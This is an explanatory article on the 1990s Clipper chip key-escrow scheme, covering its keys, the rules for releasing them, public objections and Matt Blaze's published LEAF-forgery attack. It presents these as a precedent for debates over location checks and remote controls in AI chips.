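# The Clipper chip and 1990s key escrow as a precedent for government controls in AI chips

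## Background: encryption, wiretaps and export controls

In April 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, a tamper-resistant encryption chip meant mainly for telephones. It scrambled calls with a strong cipher, and two federal agencies were to hold keys that investigators could use to unscramble them. This is a form of key escrow, in which a third party keeps copies of the keys needed to decrypt a user's data and releases them under stated conditions. Almost nobody bought the chip, and by the end of the decade the government had given up the wider policy. Since 2025, Nvidia, the leading designer of the chips that train and run AI systems, and others have cited this history to argue against proposals to build location checks or remote controls into those chips.

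The Clipper chip, a telephone-encryption device from 1993, failed for several reasons, and some of them apply to AI chips in data centres much more than others do. Working out which ones apply requires a little knowledge of cryptography and export law.

### Keys, signatures and tamper-resistant hardware

Encryption turns readable data into ciphertext, which is unreadable without the right key. The key is a number, usually a very long one. In symmetric encryption, the sender and receiver use the same key, which is fast but requires them to share the key secretly beforehand. Public-key cryptography avoids this problem by using a pair of mathematically related keys. The owner publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. Practical systems tend to combine the two methods. Two devices use public-key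 techniques to agree on a fresh symmetric key, called the session key, which then encrypts a single call or message.

A key pair can also be used to create a digital signature. The owner computes the signature from the message and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check it. The check fails if even one character of the message has changed, so a valid signature shows who produced the message and that nobody has altered it since. It does not hide the message. The cryptographer Matt Blaze recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that Clipper's access feature relied on symmetric keys alone. The location checks and operating licences now being discussed for AI chips rely largely on signatures. Either the chip signs a reply with a key stored inside it, or an authority signs a permission that the chip can verify.

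A cipher's strength depends partly on the length of its key, measured in bits. An attacker who has no faster method can try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the work. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), the usual commercial cipher of the time, had a 56-bit key, which allows about 72 quadrillion possible keys. Skipjack, the cipher in the Clipper chip, had an 80-bit key, which allows nearly 17 million times as many.

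The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of a study of US cryptography policy, describes how a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke a 40-bit key in January 1996. His single $83,000 graphics computer tested more than 830,000 keys a second and found the key in eight days; searching every key would have taken 15. At the same rate, a full search would take roughly 2,700 years for 56-bit keys and about 45 billion years for 80-bit keys. These comparisons are rough, since the time per trial varies by cipher and a rich attacker can build special machines or run thousands of them at once. But the differences in search time explain why people in 1993 regarded 40 bits as weak, 56 as adequate against most snoopers and 80 as strong.

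Key length protects a user only against people who lack the key. An investigator with a copy can decrypt a message encrypted with an 80-bit key as easily as one encrypted with a 40-bit key, so Clipper could offer the public a strong cipher and still leave wiretaps workable.

The government wanted a chip because users can alter encryption software, and could simply delete a part that gave investigators access. Tamper-resistant hardware makes this much harder. The manufacturer seals the secret keys and the program inside a chip designed to be very difficult to open, probe or modify, even in a laboratory. Clipper's designers used this protection to hide the classified Skipjack algorithm and a secret key common to all compatible devices. Banks use tamper-resistant hardware to keep thieves out, but Clipper's hardware also had to resist tampering by its owner. A control in an AI chip would likewise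 have to resist a data-centre operator who wanted to remove it.

### Legal at home, a munition abroad

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that fitted between the base of an ordinary telephone and its handset. It digitised the caller's voice and encrypted it with DES, provided the person at the other end had one too. Blaze, who worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, writes that this made eavesdropping effectively infeasible with the technology of the day, both for criminals and for police with a court order. US law let Americans make, sell and use encryption as strong as they liked. When officials learned of AT&T's plans, they worried that criminals would buy the device to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and designs ciphers for the government, then hurriedly drew up an escrowed alternative.

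A ban on devices like AT&T's would have needed a new law, but the US government could already restrict exports of encryption through licensing. It classed most encryption as a munition, under the same rules as rocket launchers, so a company that wanted to sell it abroad needed a licence from the State Department. The department had no deadline and could refuse on very general grounds, and the company could not challenge a refusal in court. Some products fell under the Commerce Department's less strict rules instead. Commerce had to decide within 120 days, and the courts could review its decisions. Under a 1992 agreement with the software industry, these products included mass-market programs that used certain ciphers with 40-bit keys. The National Research Council's committee looked for a technical basis for the 40-bit figure, found none, and supposed that it was a political compromise.

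Export controls formally applied to foreign sales, but they also shaped what Americans could buy. US information technology companies made about half their sales abroad. Programming a strong version for home and a weak one for export was cheap enough, but a company then had to market, manufacture, support and maintain two products. Many preferred to ship a single product weak enough to pass export review. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. American customers could replace it with a stronger one, but the committee expected that most would not. Netscape did make two versions of its web browser. The boxed version for the United States and Canada offered 128-bit keys, while the version anybody could download was limited to exportable strength. Far more Americans used the download because it was easier to get.

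Uncertainty about the rules added to the pressure on companies. The reasons for a refusal could be classified, so a company might never learn what to change. Officials even claimed control over programs that contained no encryption but had an interface through which users could add it. One company told the committee that, because it expected export hurdles, it had removed every cryptographic function from a product, even those for checking users' identities, which the rules treated leniently.

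The committee concluded that export controls pushed large vendors toward a "lowest common denominator" and weakened many of the integrated products sold in the United States. The FBI had told the committee in a written statement that the controls may well have slowed the spread of encryption at home. The effect is probably real, since the software industry complained about it and the FBI acknowledged it, but its size is harder to judge. Full-strength specialised security products stayed on sale in America throughout, and few people anywhere used encryption in the mid-1990s, so the committee could not separate the effect of the rules from lack of interest.

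In Blaze's account, the government used export licensing to put pressure on manufacturers and offered Clipper as an inducement, since those who adopted the escrowed chip would get strong encryption that they could also sell freely abroad. The government could leave all other encryption legal and still hope that the market would choose Clipper. That hope depended on the export rules staying strict, but Washington relaxed them later in the 1990s.

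The export rules also worked far better on hardware than on software. The National Research Council noted that officials could control encryption hardware in about the same way as conventional arms. Software was harder to control because anyone could copy it perfectly at almost no cost and send it over a telephone line. By March 1996 the security company Trusted Information Systems had counted 1,181 cryptography products worldwide. Many of the foreign ones were poor, judging from the brochures and manuals the council's committee read, and few were built into the general-purpose software that most customers wanted. Still, a determined foreign buyer could get encryption from a supplier outside the United States.

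### Export controls on AI chips

The United States now requires export licences for advanced AI chips, which, unlike software, cannot be copied over a telephone line. It began to restrict sales of Nvidia's most powerful chips to China in August 2022, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026), and introduced sweeping rules on advanced chips that October. According to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, the government tightened the rules in 2023, introduced a worldwide licence requirement in January 2025 that the Trump administration declined to enforce, allowed licensed sales to China of some chips below the top tier, and in November 2026 added licence requirements for five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 of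 Nvidia's H100s had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, as Infobae's *Un tercio de la IA de China funcionaría con chips* (2026) reports. Nvidia makes buyers of its high-end servers accept inspections, but in one case described in GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*, smugglers allegedly showed American inspectors dummy servers and used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers. Because inspections can fail, there is interest in checks that stay with the chip. Nvidia has said that it will require some data centres outside the United States to use a tracking tool, and the Chip Security Act, a bill first introduced in Congress in 2025, would require location verification. Other proposals would let someone limit or stop a chip after its sale. Such features, whether in the chip or in its firmware, are called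 hardware-enabled mechanisms.

In 1993 officials used export licences as pressure to get a wiretapping feature into telephones. Today officials want to enforce the licence requirement itself, and a feature in AI chips would be a means of doing so.

### Evasion, abuse and the word "backdoor"

A control built into a device can fail through evasion, when the device's user escapes it. For example, a van driver evades a control when he unplugs the tracker his employer installed. The dummy servers are another example, although there the smugglers deceived an inspector rather than bypassing a control in a chip.

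A control that works as its designers intended can also fail through abuse by outsiders, in which an unauthorised party gets hold of it and uses it against the device's user. For example, suppose a landlord keeps spare keys to every flat in a building for emergencies. A burglar who steals one can enter a flat even though its lock works and the tenant has done nothing wrong.

Critics of Clipper raised concerns about both evasion and abuse by outsiders almost at once. Blaze recalls people asking why criminals would choose an encryption system that the government had announced it could decrypt, and how officials would guard the database of keys. Many people also distrusted the government itself as the authorised holder of the keys, an objection that a better chip would not have answered.

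Each failure needs its own evidence. An employer who finds the tracker unplugged doesn't learn whether a stranger could log in and follow the van. Fixing one failure can also make the other worse. If the employer welds the tracker to the chassis, the driver can't remove it even after a stalker obtains the password. Anyone who cites Clipper against a control in an AI chip therefore needs to say which failure they expect.

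The term "kill switch" tends to be used loosely in the current debate over AI chips. A kill switch lets someone other than the owner disable a device remotely. A tool that only reports a chip's location does not fit that definition. A chip that stops working when its operating licence expires comes much closer, because whoever can withhold the renewal can shut the chip down.

People disagree about what "backdoor" means. Broadly, it is any means of access or control that bypasses a device's normal protections. A narrower definition also requires the means to be secret, which excludes a feature that the manufacturer documents and the buyer knows about. Blaze uses the broad sense when he writes of Clipper's "back door". Clipper had no backdoor in the narrow sense, because the government disclosed the access feature when it announced the chip.

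## How the Clipper chip gave the government access

In *Public Encryption Management* (1993), the directive that launched the chip, President Clinton promised not to conceal from the public that law enforcement would have access to the keys. The White House published the directive on 16 April 1993 with a press statement and a set of questions and answers. Clinton told the Attorney General to ask makers of encrypted communications equipment to install the chip, and to find suitable bodies to hold the keys. He gave the Commerce Department six months to write a federal standard for buying and using such devices.

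In February 1994, after nearly ten months, the Department of Commerce approved the Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES), which its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had drafted. NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) covers sensitive but unclassified speech, faxes and computer data sent over telephone lines. It names the Skipjack cipher and the method of government access but doesn't fully describe either, because both were classified. Manufacturers needed a security clearance and an agreement with the NSA to read the specifications.

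The NSA designed the system, and two Californian companies made the chips. Mykotronx did the detailed circuit design and programmed the finished chips, while VLSI Technology fabricated them. John Podesta, an assistant to the President, described this division of work in July 1993 in his answers to 114 questions from a working group on digital privacy. He dated Mykotronx's contract to late 1991, before AT&T announced its encrypted telephone. This seems to conflict with Blaze's account of a hurried response to that product. Officials may have heard about the telephone well in advance, or the chip may already have been in development and AT&T's plans only sped it up.

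The same two companies produced a larger chip called Capstone. It had everything in Clipper, plus functions for agreeing on keys, making digital signatures and generating random numbers. Clipper was meant for telephones, while Capstone went into a card that plugged into a computer. Its first intended use was secure e-mail for the Defense Department.

On 4 February 1994, Attorney General Janet Reno named NIST and the Treasury Department's Automated Systems Division as the two agencies that would hold the keys. The U.S. Department of Justice (1994) explained that she chose them because they could protect sensitive information and still respond quickly when investigators ran into an encrypted call.

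### Voluntary use, with inducements

Businesses and private citizens did not have to use the chip. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994), the notice that accompanied the standard, describes its use as "totally voluntary", even for federal agencies.

The administration did not at first rule out a law restricting stronger encryption. In its April 1993 questions and answers, the White House said that whether to seek such a law if a technical solution failed was a fundamental policy question for a later review. By July, Podesta wrote that the administration would not propose one. He reasoned that escrowed devices might become the easiest privacy protection to get, in which case regulating private encryption would be an imprudent and far more drastic step. The White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994)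 went further and disclaimed any intention of restricting domestic encryption or mandating a particular technology.

The government offered inducements rather than using compulsion, and one of these was easier export. In April 1993 the White House expected to grant export licences case by case to US companies that wanted to protect their own communications abroad. By February 1994 it was promising procedures for exporting escrowed products to most countries, while still restricting exports of the most sophisticated non-escrowed encryption.

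The government also meant to create a market by buying the chip. The Attorney General was to buy several thousand devices with money from a forfeited-assets fund. The EES simplified later purchases because agencies could now require escrowed encryption without first getting a formal waiver of the older standard, DES. Podesta expected private buyers to follow, since they had often bought secure products that government purchasing had created. NIST estimated that the escrow system would cost about $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run.

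### Programming a chip and splitting its key

Clipper depended on three kinds of key, all 80 bits long.

| Key | Who had it | What it encrypted |
|---|---|---|
| Session key | The two devices in a call | The conversation |
| Unit key | One chip, with the two escrow agencies each holding a half | A copy of the session key |
| Family key | Every compatible chip, and the investigators' decryption machine | The whole access field sent with the call |

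*Key Escrowing Today*, a September 1994 article by Dorothy Denning and Miles Smid, gives the fullest public account of how officials created and handled these keys. Both had a part in the project. Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, had reviewed the system as an outside expert, and Smid managed the escrow programme at NIST.

Clipper chips left the factory without keys. Staff programmed them in a vault-like room with officers from both escrow agencies present. If one agency's only officer had to step out, everyone left and the officers locked the room. The equipment could program about 120 chips an hour. Each chip received a 32-bit serial number, its own unit key and the shared family key, and would accept these values only once.

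A computer in the same room split the unit key with an operation called exclusive-or, or XOR. XOR compares two strings of bits position by position and gives a 1 where they differ and a 0 where they match. Here is how it works with an 8-bit key:

```
First agency's half      10110010
Second agency's half     01101100
                         --------
Unit key (XOR)           11011110
```

Each "half" is as long as the key. Suppose a thief steals the first half, 10110010. If the second half is also 10110010, the unit key is 00000000. If the second half is 01001101, the unit key is 11111111. Exactly one second half would produce each of the 256 possible unit keys, and the computer chose the halves at random, so all 256 keys remain equally likely and the thief has learned nothing about the real one.

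Because the key was split with XOR, a thief who stole one part would still have to search for all 80 bits. Cutting the key in half would have been much less secure. A thief who stole the first four digits of the 8-bit key would have only 16 possibilities left to try, and a thief who stole half of a real 80-bit key would have to find only the other 40 bits. The MIT student broke a key of that length in eight days.

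The computer encrypted every key half under another key, which both agencies had helped to create, so neither agency could read even its own halves without the other's help. It then wrote the two sets of halves onto separate floppy disks, and officers from each agency carried their set back to their agency's safes.

Protection was weaker in the programming room. Podesta had said in 1993 that each agency would generate its own half of the key, and the EES required this. In the process that Denning and Smid describe, however, a single computer generated the unit key and both halves, drawing on random values from the two agencies. During a programming session, one machine therefore handled all the secrets that the split was supposed to keep apart. The officers ran a program to erase them afterwards and locked the hard disks in a safe. When a member of the public complained that the chip did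 not truly enforce two-party control, NIST conceded that this had not been an original design criterion and that it would rely on administrative controls.

### What happened during a call

Two Clipper telephones first had to establish a shared session key, which they did outside the chip. AT&T's device used a public-key method in which each telephone sent the other a public value, then combined the value it received with its own secret to compute the same session key. Someone who recorded both public values could not feasibly compute the key. Each telephone then passed the session key to its Clipper chip.

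Before the conversation could begin, the chip built the Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF), a 128-bit block that travelled with the encrypted call. The chip first encrypted the session key under its unit key, producing 80 bits. It then added its 32-bit serial number and a 16-bit checksum, a short number computed from other data so that a recipient can detect errors or tampering, and encrypted all 128 bits under the family key.

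The receiving chip would not decrypt the call until it had received a valid LEAF. It already had the session key and did not need the LEAF for decryption, so without this rule a user could have deleted the LEAF from the transmission and kept the strong cipher.

The receiving chip could not check the whole LEAF, because it lacked the sender's unit key and so could not decrypt the copy of the session key inside. Blaze concluded from experiments on a Capstone card that the chip relied on the checksum alone. The checksum depended on the current session key and on a number that changed with each session, so a LEAF copied from an earlier call failed the test. But a 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, and Blaze showed in 1994 that this was too few to prevent forgery.

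### From interception to plaintext

A wiretap on a Clipper telephone went through the following steps:

1. Investigators obtained a court order and took it to the telephone company, which routed the suspect's line to a monitoring site.
2. If the calls appeared to be encrypted, the investigators recorded them and passed them through a decryption machine, a personal computer with a special circuit board. The machine used the family key to open the LEAF and displayed the chip's serial number. The session key was still encrypted under the unit key.
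3. The investigators sent the serial number to both escrow agencies and certified that they had legal authority for the wiretap.
4. Two officers from each agency took the matching half from a safe and carried it to the monitoring site on a disk. They checked that the decryption machine was the one named in the request, then loaded their disks.
5. The machine decrypted the halves and combined them by XOR to recover the unit key.
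6. With the unit key it decrypted the session key in the LEAF, and with the session key it decrypted the call.

Each call had a new session key but used the same unit key. The investigators could therefore repeat the last step for every later call, almost as it happened, without going back to the agencies. They could also decrypt the calls they had recorded while waiting for the unit key.

Investigators needed only one chip's unit key to hear both sides of a call, because the final EES required the same session key in both directions. NIST added this requirement to the draft standard after a commenter pointed out that, with a separate session key for each direction, investigators would need authority against both parties or would hear only one of them.

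This process was slow at first. Denning and Smid write that in June 1994 there was a single prototype decryption machine, and much of the work relied on people carrying floppy disks. The agencies had not yet released any operational key, so the system was untested in a real case. The designers planned to send the key halves electronically in a later version and hoped to let investigators begin decrypting within two hours of a valid request.

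The unit key also gave more access than any single wiretap required, because it could decrypt any recorded call the chip had made or would make. Wiretap law limited its use, since an order covered a particular line and investigators needed new authority if the suspect moved the device to another number. But the chip itself set no time limit on the key. An industry commenter told NIST that designers could have prevented this exposure technically. NIST answered that procedures would control the use of unit keys and that later chips might add technical controls.

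In the 1994 system, an investigator had to order the decryption machine to erase the key by the time the court order expired. The machine's confirmation went to the two escrow agencies. If they received no confirmation within a set period, they were to alert the Justice Department, which would investigate. The later version was meant to erase the key automatically.

### The rules for releasing keys

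The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorization Procedures for Release of Encryption Key Components in Conjunction with Intercepts* (1994) sets out separate rules for federal criminal wiretaps, foreign-intelligence wiretaps and wiretaps under state law. All three sets of rules require investigators to already have legal authority to intercept the communications, so Clipper did not expand that authority.

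Investigators had to certify that they had legal authority for the wiretap, identify the source of that authority by docket number or similar means, and state when it expired. They also had to name their agency and the person responsible, confirm that the calls used escrowed encryption, and give the serial numbers of both the suspect's chip and the decryption machine. They did not give the suspect's name. The escrow agencies' records matched serial numbers to key halves and did not show who owned a device.

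In federal cases a government attorney also had to confirm the certification in writing, but could do so later, "as soon thereafter as practicable". The agencies were to release the key halves once they received the certification, and the rules did not require investigators to show them the court order. An investigator who lied could therefore have obtained a key before anybody outside the investigation checked. To catch this later, the Justice Department had to verify in every federal case that the authorisation existed. For state wiretaps a chief prosecutor had to make the request personally, but the department did not have to check the authorisation, although it was allowed to.

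Each set of rules for releasing keys ends with a clause that gives intercepted people no rights under those rules. If officials broke the rules during an otherwise lawful wiretap, a defendant could not use the breach to have the evidence thrown out. Officials who wiretapped without legal authority could still be prosecuted.

The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) notes that in ordinary escrow, the parties can see the terms and the agent has legal obligations. Clipper telephone buyers, however, had not negotiated any terms with NIST or the Treasury, and could not enforce the ones the Justice Department had written.

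The physical precautions were more thorough. Two people had to be present to open a safe, and the officers moved disks in numbered packages that would show tampering. Each agency kept duplicates at a second site in case of fire or sabotage, and logged every time somebody handled the keys. Denning and Smid thought these measures made the risk of unauthorised access negligible, but stated that their article did not assess how effective the safeguards were.

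### Objections and replies

NIST invited public comments on the draft standard in July 1993. It heard from 22 government organisations, 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals. Nearly all the industry organisations and individuals were opposed, though not all of them had reached their views independently. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, collected and forwarded 225 of the comments, and over 80 per cent of the industry and individual responses repeated its points, which the government still had to answer.

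Many critics objected to the secrecy of the cipher. On the day of the announcement, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a group concerned with the effects of computing on society, published *Computer Professionals Call for Public Debate on New Government Encryption Initiative* (1993), which called for the release of the technical data behind the scheme. Fifteen industry organisations and 193 individuals later complained to NIST about the secrecy. Some said that nobody could evaluate a cipher they could not see, and one suspected that there was a second, hidden way in.

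The government replied that there was no such trapdoor, and that publishing Skipjack would defeat the purpose of the chip because anyone could then build devices that used the strong cipher without the escrow feature. Podesta added that foreign adversaries would gain an extremely secure cipher. Officials invited outside cryptographers to examine Skipjack and report what they found, in order to reassure the public without publishing the cipher.

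Five outside experts accepted the government's invitation to review Skipjack, the chip's encryption algorithm. In July 1993, Brickell, Denning and colleagues reported three conclusions in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*. First, if the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would be 36 years before trying every Skipjack key cost as little as trying every DES key did in 1993, because Skipjack's key was 24 bits longer. Second, there was no significant risk that an attacker could find a shortcut that avoided the full search. Third, Skipjack's strength did not depend on keeping the algorithm secret.

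These conclusions deserved some weight. The reviewers had seen the complete design and run their own tests, and they put their names to the result. But they had only about five weeks, including two three-day meetings, and they acknowledged that an evaluation on the NSA's scale would take many years. They concentrated instead on how the NSA had designed and tested the cipher, so they relied heavily on what its staff told them. NSA employees also helped program and run the reviewers' tests. One reviewer, David Maher of AT&T, was also working at the time on using the chip in his company's telephone device.

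The report was also limited to the cipher. It left the rest of the system for a final report because the government was still designing the escrow arrangements. The weakness that Blaze found the following year was in the LEAF's checksum, so a sound review of Skipjack could not have ruled it out.

The NSA declassified Skipjack in 1998, after the government had abandoned Clipper, and NIST put the cipher's description on its website on 24 June. Eight days later Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) published *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts*, which showed that a variant of Skipjack with three of its 320 XOR operations removed could be broken in about a million steps of computation. The attack did not break Skipjack itself, and the reviewers' verdict on it survived this first week of public study. Still, open publication had produced detailed criticism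 within days, of a kind that the interim report had not offered.

The reviewers' third conclusion meant that the cipher's secrecy was not needed to protect users' calls, and mainly protected the escrow feature and the NSA's design techniques. Publishing the cipher would have answered the critics, but it would also have let manufacturers use it without building in the government's access.

The stored keys also worried people, because anyone who obtained both halves of a chip's key could read its traffic. Officials responded that the halves were held by separate agencies, encrypted and kept in guarded safes. These measures protected well against a burglar or a corrupt clerk at one agency, but less well against collusion between the two agencies or theft from the room where the chips were programmed.

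The secrets inside the chips also needed protection. After a commenter doubted that the Clipper chip was tamper-resistant, NIST estimated that specialised laboratories would need one to four years and $1 million to $4 million to break into it. A laboratory that succeeded would have obtained the family key used by every compatible chip. With that key alone, it could have read serial numbers but not conversations. If it had also extracted Skipjack and the method for building the LEAF, it could have made telephones that worked with genuine Clipper devices but gave investigators nothing useful.

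Distrust of the agencies was harder to address through engineering. Ten industry organisations, 199 individuals and one federal organisation told NIST that the system might infringe individual rights, and some argued that the government could not serve as an independent escrow agent. Both chosen agencies belonged to the executive branch, as did the FBI, the first law-enforcement user. NIST had also drafted the standard and employed the manager of the escrow programme. NIST replied that these were policy questions, separate from a technical standard. It also passed on the Justice Department's assurance that the EES was fully consistent with privacy rights, but that department was part of the executive branch too, so critics who distrusted the branch had little reason to accept the assurance.

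One industry organisation and 20 individuals doubted that criminals would use the chip at all. NIST answered only that the administration wanted to make strong encryption widely available and affordable. Podesta had been more candid, saying he expected people intent on avoiding wiretaps to buy other products or to encrypt their calls with a second device before the Clipper chip encrypted them again. If they used a second device, investigators could obtain both halves of the unit key and decrypt the Clipper layer, but the call would still be encrypted with a key that no agency held. Podesta argued that the vast majority of buyers would choose the escrowed product anyway, because it would be secure, easy to use and readily available.

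## The flaws researchers found in the escrow mechanism

Officials accepted that some people would avoid the Clipper chip, but they needed to stop anyone from using its strong cipher, Skipjack, while withholding the LEAF, the field that let investigators recover the session key. In 1994 Matt Blaze found several ways to withhold the LEAF and still use Skipjack. The most robust repair he suggested was a longer checksum, but the following year two other researchers described attacks that it would not have stopped.

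### Blaze's experiments

The NSA itself supplied the equipment. Blaze recalls that when a group from the agency visited Bell Laboratories to explain key escrow, he and his colleague Steve Bellovin asked, half joking, whether they could post a summary online, and the visitors agreed. A week after the summary appeared, the NSA invited Blaze to its Maryland headquarters, and he came home with prototypes of Tessera, the plug-in computer card that held the larger Capstone chip. The agency asked him to play with them and perhaps find interesting uses, and agreed that he could publish his results.

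Most criticism of the scheme at the time was either political or depended on classified details. Blaze asked what forced a user to send a valid LEAF, which he could test by experiment. To experiment on a Clipper telephone, he would have had to remove the chip, work out what each pin did and build an interface. But the card plugged into a reader on his workstation, so he could write programs to send it data and record its responses. Blaze reports in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) that he used only this standard interface. He did not try to break the cipher or open the chip.

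Two of the card's functions mattered. One generated a LEAF for the current session key, together with an initialisation vector (IV), a 64-bit starting value that makes the same message encrypt differently each time. The other loaded an IV and LEAF that had arrived from someone else. The card would not decrypt anything until this second step had succeeded, so Blaze fed it faulty LEAFs to find out what it checked:

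- It rejected a LEAF if he changed any one of the 128 bits.
- It rejected a LEAF left over from an earlier session key.
- It rejected a LEAF paired with the wrong IV.

These checks blocked the most obvious tricks, but they all depended on the 16-bit checksum. The card could not verify the serial number and, without the sender's unit key, could not distinguish a real encrypted session key from 80 random bits.

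In most protocols, the party that needs a piece of data is present to check it. Investigators needed the LEAF but took no part in the call, so they had to rely on a chip held by the people they were tapping. Blaze thought investigators could do little more to protect their interests once the devices were in use.

### Two users who both bypass escrow

Blaze called software "rogue" if it used Skipjack without giving investigators a usable LEAF. The easiest kind of rogue software to build works only if both users have it.

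One method hides the LEAF by having the sender scramble it and the receiver unscramble it before passing it to the chip. Two devices that agree on a session key by a public-key method usually share many more secret bits than the 80 they need, and they can use 128 of the spare bits for the scrambling. The Tessera card did not give users access to these spare bits, so they would have needed to run a second key exchange in software.

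In another method, which Blaze called LEAF feedback, the sender discards the LEAF instead of sending it. The receiver, who already has the session key, uses their own card to generate a new IV and LEAF, then loads both back into it. The card accepts this LEAF because it is genuine.

The receiver now has a different IV from the sender, but this turns out to matter very little. A common way to encrypt a long message is cipher block chaining, which mixes each block of plaintext (P) with the previous block of ciphertext (C) before encrypting it. The IV stands in for the missing block at the start. If E is encryption, D is decryption and ⊕ is the XOR operation, then:

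```
Encrypting:   C1 = E(P1 ⊕ IV)     C2 = E(P2 ⊕ C1)
Decrypting:   P1 = D(C1) ⊕ IV     P2 = D(C2) ⊕ C1
```

A wrong initialization vector garbles only the first block of plaintext, because the receiver decrypts every later block using ciphertext that arrived intact. The sender therefore only has to start the message with eight meaningless bytes. Blaze also worked out versions of this trick for the other three standard modes of encryption.

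LEAF feedback needs no search and causes almost no delay. It may also have been an old idea. On the day the news broke, David Koontz (1994) claimed in a mailing-list message to have been saying for more than a year that a user could keep a LEAF and feed it back to the chip.

Blaze considered these methods the hardest to prevent but the smaller threat, because a rogue user could not talk securely to an ordinary one. Two people who can both install the same modified software can also both install a different encryption program. The modified software would let them use Skipjack, which they might trust more than the alternatives, but it would not let them talk securely to the large population of ordinary users that the government hoped to create.

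### One user who bypasses escrow alone

A rogue user who could communicate with people using unmodified devices was a greater threat to the government. That user has to send a LEAF that the other person's chip will accept but that contains no usable session key. Blaze had found that reusing an old LEAF fails. The user also cannot damage only the part that holds the session key, because encryption under the family key spreads any change across the whole field.

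Blaze's program instead generated random 128-bit strings and tested each one on his own card to see whether it was a valid LEAF. When the card decrypted a string with the family key, the result was effectively random too, so the 16 bits in the checksum's position had a 1 in 65,536 chance of being correct. A string that passed on his card would also pass on the receiver's. An investigator who decrypted it would find a meaningless serial number and 80 random bits in place of the encrypted session key.

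On average the search takes 65,536 tries. Blaze measured about 38 milliseconds per try, so the average time is:

```
65,536 × 0.038 seconds ≈ 2,490 seconds ≈ 42 minutes
```

Luck makes a large difference to any one search. At this speed, about one in 18 would last more than two hours.

Some accounts from 1994 give a shorter time. Bellovin's summary, *Matt Blaze's Clipper attack* (1994), assumes 32,768 tries at about 50 milliseconds each, which takes 28 minutes. That number of tries is too low because the family key hides the checksum inside each random string, so the attacker can't tell which values he has already tried and will repeat many of them. Halving the 65,536 possible checksums would be correct if he could try each one only once, since he would then find the right one halfway through the list on average. Blaze's draft of 20 May also gave 28 minutes, but his August paper changed the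 figure to 42.

An attacker could reduce the wait by running more cards in parallel. Sixty cards would find a forgery in under 45 seconds. Direct access to a Clipper or Capstone chip might be several orders of magnitude faster than going through the card, though Blaze did not expect the government to allow unrestricted sales of bare chips. An e-mail program could also prepare session keys and forged LEAFs in advance.

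Blaze built two versions of a file-encryption program, one following the rules and one rogue, to show that the attack worked in practice. The rogue version took 30 to 50 minutes longer to encrypt, but it did so in the background and otherwise worked identically. He could not test the attack on official software because none was yet in wide use, and he warned that the production card would probably perform differently from his prototype.

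Forging a LEAF was much harder in a telephone call. Callers would not wait 42 minutes to connect, and they could not search in advance because the session key depended partly on the other telephone. Frankel and Yung identified another obstacle in *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited* (1995). In a two-way call, both telephones sent a LEAF for the same session key, so if only one user sent a forgery, investigators could recover the key from the other user's LEAF, although they would need that user's unit key. The attack therefore suited a user acting alone only in e-mail, stored files and other one-way uses.

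Ken Shirriff suspected the checksum before Blaze did. Blaze credits him with pointing out, in an online discussion group on 27 January 1994, that someone might defeat it by brute force. An outsider could see the possible weakness without a card because the government had disclosed the checksum's length.

### The government's reply

Blaze sent a draft to his contacts at the NSA in April 1994, and recalls that they reacted with good humour. In May somebody passed a copy to *The New York Times*. Some AT&T executives did not understand why a company researcher would want to publish the work, but the managers of Bell Laboratories supported Blaze. On 2 June the newspaper ran Markoff's *Flaw Discovered in Federal Plan for Wiretapping* (1994) at the top of its front page. Markoff reported that NSA officials did not dispute the flaw. Dorothy Denning, who had reviewed Skipjack for the government, told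 him she did not think the flaw undermined Clipper.

NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, issued the same day, conceded that users could nullify the access feature, but only with "substantial time and trouble", and added that government researchers had known and accepted this. It quoted Blaze's view that the delay made the method impractical for live telephone calls. NIST expected, as Podesta had in 1993, that anyone who wanted to escape a wiretap would use a device without escrow or add a second layer of encryption, because either would be simpler.

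A technical fact sheet followed, which Paul Ferguson (1994) forwarded to a mailing list under the title *NIST responds to LEAF-blower*. It explains why the checksum was so short. Industry engineers at first opposed any checksum, because a single transmission error in the LEAF could then stop a call from connecting. They eventually accepted one on condition that the whole LEAF stayed within 128 bits. The encrypted session key took up 80 bits. The designers had planned a 25-bit serial number but lengthened it to 32 bits so that several manufacturers could each have their own range. This left 16 bits for the checksum.

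NIST maintained that the designers had fully understood attacks like Blaze's from the start. Its fact sheet contains no evidence from the design period, but the claim is plausible because Shirriff, an outsider, had noticed the problem. NIST also reported that the NSA had already added safeguards to the production version of the card, but did not say what they were.

A spokesman for AT&T, which was selling Clipper telephones, told the online newsletter CyberWire Dispatch, in *Jacking in from the SNAFU Port* (1994), that Blaze's work had nothing to do with the standard for voice, fax and low-speed data, and that a Tessera user could get at the LEAF while a Clipper user could not. This was a fair point about a sealed telephone, but the chip inside used the same kind of LEAF, and Frankel and Yung later carried out their own attack on actual Clipper chips.

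NIST was right about live calls, and Blaze agreed that telephones were perhaps the government's richest source of wiretap intelligence. But NIST said little about e-mail and stored files, where a 42-minute delay might not matter. Most of the "trouble" would also have fallen on whoever first wrote the rogue software. Blaze expected that others could install it as a patch with little or no skill, and compared it to the pirate cable-television descramblers and cracked software already in circulation.

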